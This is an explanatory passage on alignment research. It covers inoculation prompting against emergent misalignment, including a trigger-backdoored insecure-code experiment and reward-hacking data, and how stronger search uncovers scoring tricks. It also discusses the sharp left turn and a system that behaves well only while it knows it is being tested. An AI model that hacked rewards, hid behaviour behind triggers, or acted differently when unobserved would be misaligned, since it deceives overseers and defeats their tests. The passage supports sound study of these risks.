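If an innocent explanation can change what a model learns, designers might be able to supply one deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, fine-tuned the model on these examples, and then tested it without the instruction.

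Their simplest experiment used short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered quite different questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. The resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

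The two features always appeared together in training, like the coin and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. The researchers separated them using no examples in which one appeared without the other.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Fine-tuning typically penalizes a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the training answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The penalty is about 4.6, and training can reduce it by making the model speak Spanish everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the penalty is only about 0.01, so there is almost no pressure to change how the model behaves when the instruction is absent.

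They applied the method to emergent misalignment with three sets of training data:

- insecure code
- examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success
- unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos

All three produced some broad misalignment, while similar but unobjectionable data did not. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment in every case. The models still showed the narrow trait they had been trained on, even without the instruction.

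The third set is the strongest candidate for correct training data that generalize badly, because it is the only one that contains nothing harmful. Even so, nobody has identified a goal that the model competently pursues in that case. The reward-hacking examples show the model cheating. If the designers had wanted honest work, the first fault would be in the specification, and the model would then have generalized from cheating to broader misconduct.

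The wording of the instruction matters. An instruction saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error worked on the insecure code, as did the general one about malice. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error did not work. This supports the view that the method works by explaining the examples, because if any extra text were enough, the third instruction would have worked too.

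Another experiment suggests that the designers don't always have to know the details. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code and put a trigger in the requests for the insecure ones. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved well otherwise. An instruction that described the model as evil only when a request contained "an unusual token" largely prevented the misaligned answers, although it didn't identify the trigger.

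As with the features in Soares's training set, someone still has to guess roughly what might go wrong. The guess can be vaguer, because a language model can connect "malicious" with many kinds of misconduct. The protection is incomplete. An inoculated model could still give broadly misaligned answers when the researchers told it "You write insecure code", even though that sentence didn't appear in training or ask for such answers. Tan and colleagues describe some of these results as mysterious.

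They also see the educational framing in the earlier experiment as a kind of inoculation. They cite Shah and colleagues among the work on undesired generalization, which documents a link to the 2022 research. The method is a remedy, not an example of goal misgeneralization. In the Spanish experiment, ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce a wrong goal, because the model faithfully copied its examples and the designers wanted only half of what those examples showed.

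### When the search itself finds the unfamiliar case

In most of the game experiments, the researchers moved something and watched what the agent did. Soares also worried about a system that reaches unfamiliar cases by looking for better plans. He calls this the problem of *unforeseen maximums*, in which the outcome that scores highest on a goal is one nobody thought of.

His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to give machines curiosity and creativity by rewarding them for finding new ways to compress their observations. Human discoveries often make such compression possible, since a law of physics summarizes many measurements. But a machine could score better by building a device that produces long encrypted messages, which look random, and then reveals the key, which makes them easy to compress. Compression and discovery go together in ordinary activities,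 but a powerful search may find other activities where they don't.

A real experiment from 2002 shows something similar on a small scale. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The designers hadn't listed radio reception as a feature. Soares notes that the algorithm would have produced a normal oscillator in a simulation that contained only the features people thought were relevant.

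A calculation shows how more search can expose a flaw without any change in the world or the goal. Suppose that one plan in a million is a trick that scores higher than any honest plan. A system that considers 1,000 random plans and picks the best has about a 0.1% chance of finding a trick. For a system that considers ten million, the chance is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%.

Designers who tested the first system would almost certainly conclude that its goal was fine. They could then give it more computing time, leave everything else alone, and get a system that almost always cheats.

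Yudkowsky called it a "context disaster" when a system behaves well during development but badly once it is more capable or has more options. Soares later described a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to extend to many new areas but whatever kept its goals in line does not carry over. As in goal misgeneralization, the system remains competent but fails to pursue the intended goal. In a sharp left turn, however, the growth in competence helps create the new situation.

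The objection applies to Barnett's explicit function too. GPT-4 might rate ordinary outcomes as well as a person does and still overrate some very strange ones. A planner that searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest would tend to find those. One commenter similarly argued that a system with slightly wrong values might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference. The two sides were closer on this point than much of the argument suggests. Barnett agreed that there could be "weird bugs" when a system takes optimization of a human-level description of our values to an extreme, though he hoped that a large number of well-aligned, human-level systems could help deal with them.

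Asking people doesn't always help. Soares imagines a system that searches for moral arguments that people will find convincing. In everyday life, an argument that persuades intelligent, sceptical people is often valid, but a superintelligent search might find arguments that are invalid and still extremely persuasive. If the system asks its operators whether such an argument is valid, they may say yes *because* it is so persuasive, which makes their answer useless as a label.

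Some agents in the 2022 games change their own surroundings. For example, one cuts down every tree. But those agents reached the new situation by accident as they became more skilful. None compared a vast number of possible outcomes and picked one that its training had wrongly taught it to prefer, so this part of the worry remained largely untested.

### Passing the test

Understanding people also gives a system a reason to behave well even if it does not share their goals. In 2015, Soares described a system that knows it is being observed and that its operators would disapprove of its preferences. If failing a test means that it never leaves the testing environment, it can act on those preferences only by passing every test. To do that, it needs a good model of its operators so that it can work out what they want to see.

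Moving the coin is enough to expose the mistake of a CoinRun agent that has learned to run to the right. The agent can't tell that it is being tested, so a well-chosen test works. For the system that Soares described, the important change is from being tested to not being tested, and a test can't easily reproduce that change. Every test case shares the feature of being a test, just as every training level in CoinRun had its coin at the right-hand end. Designers can try to disguise a test as ordinary use, but a more capable system would presumably be better at noticing.

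This could count as goal misgeneralization under the 2022 definitions if the feedback during training was correct and the system later used its skills for something else. The claim is also stronger than what was shown in the games, because this system would deliberately match the intended behaviour, at least until the test was over, while the coin-runner's two goals only happened to agree in training.

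Researchers have since reported that some language models can recognize likely tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working would not be enough for a very capable system. They wanted designers to know exactly what problem the system was meant to solve and why they could expect it to succeed. Soares added that operators should be able to inspect the system's world-model and decision procedure, so that they could look for signs of deception even after it had passed all its tests.
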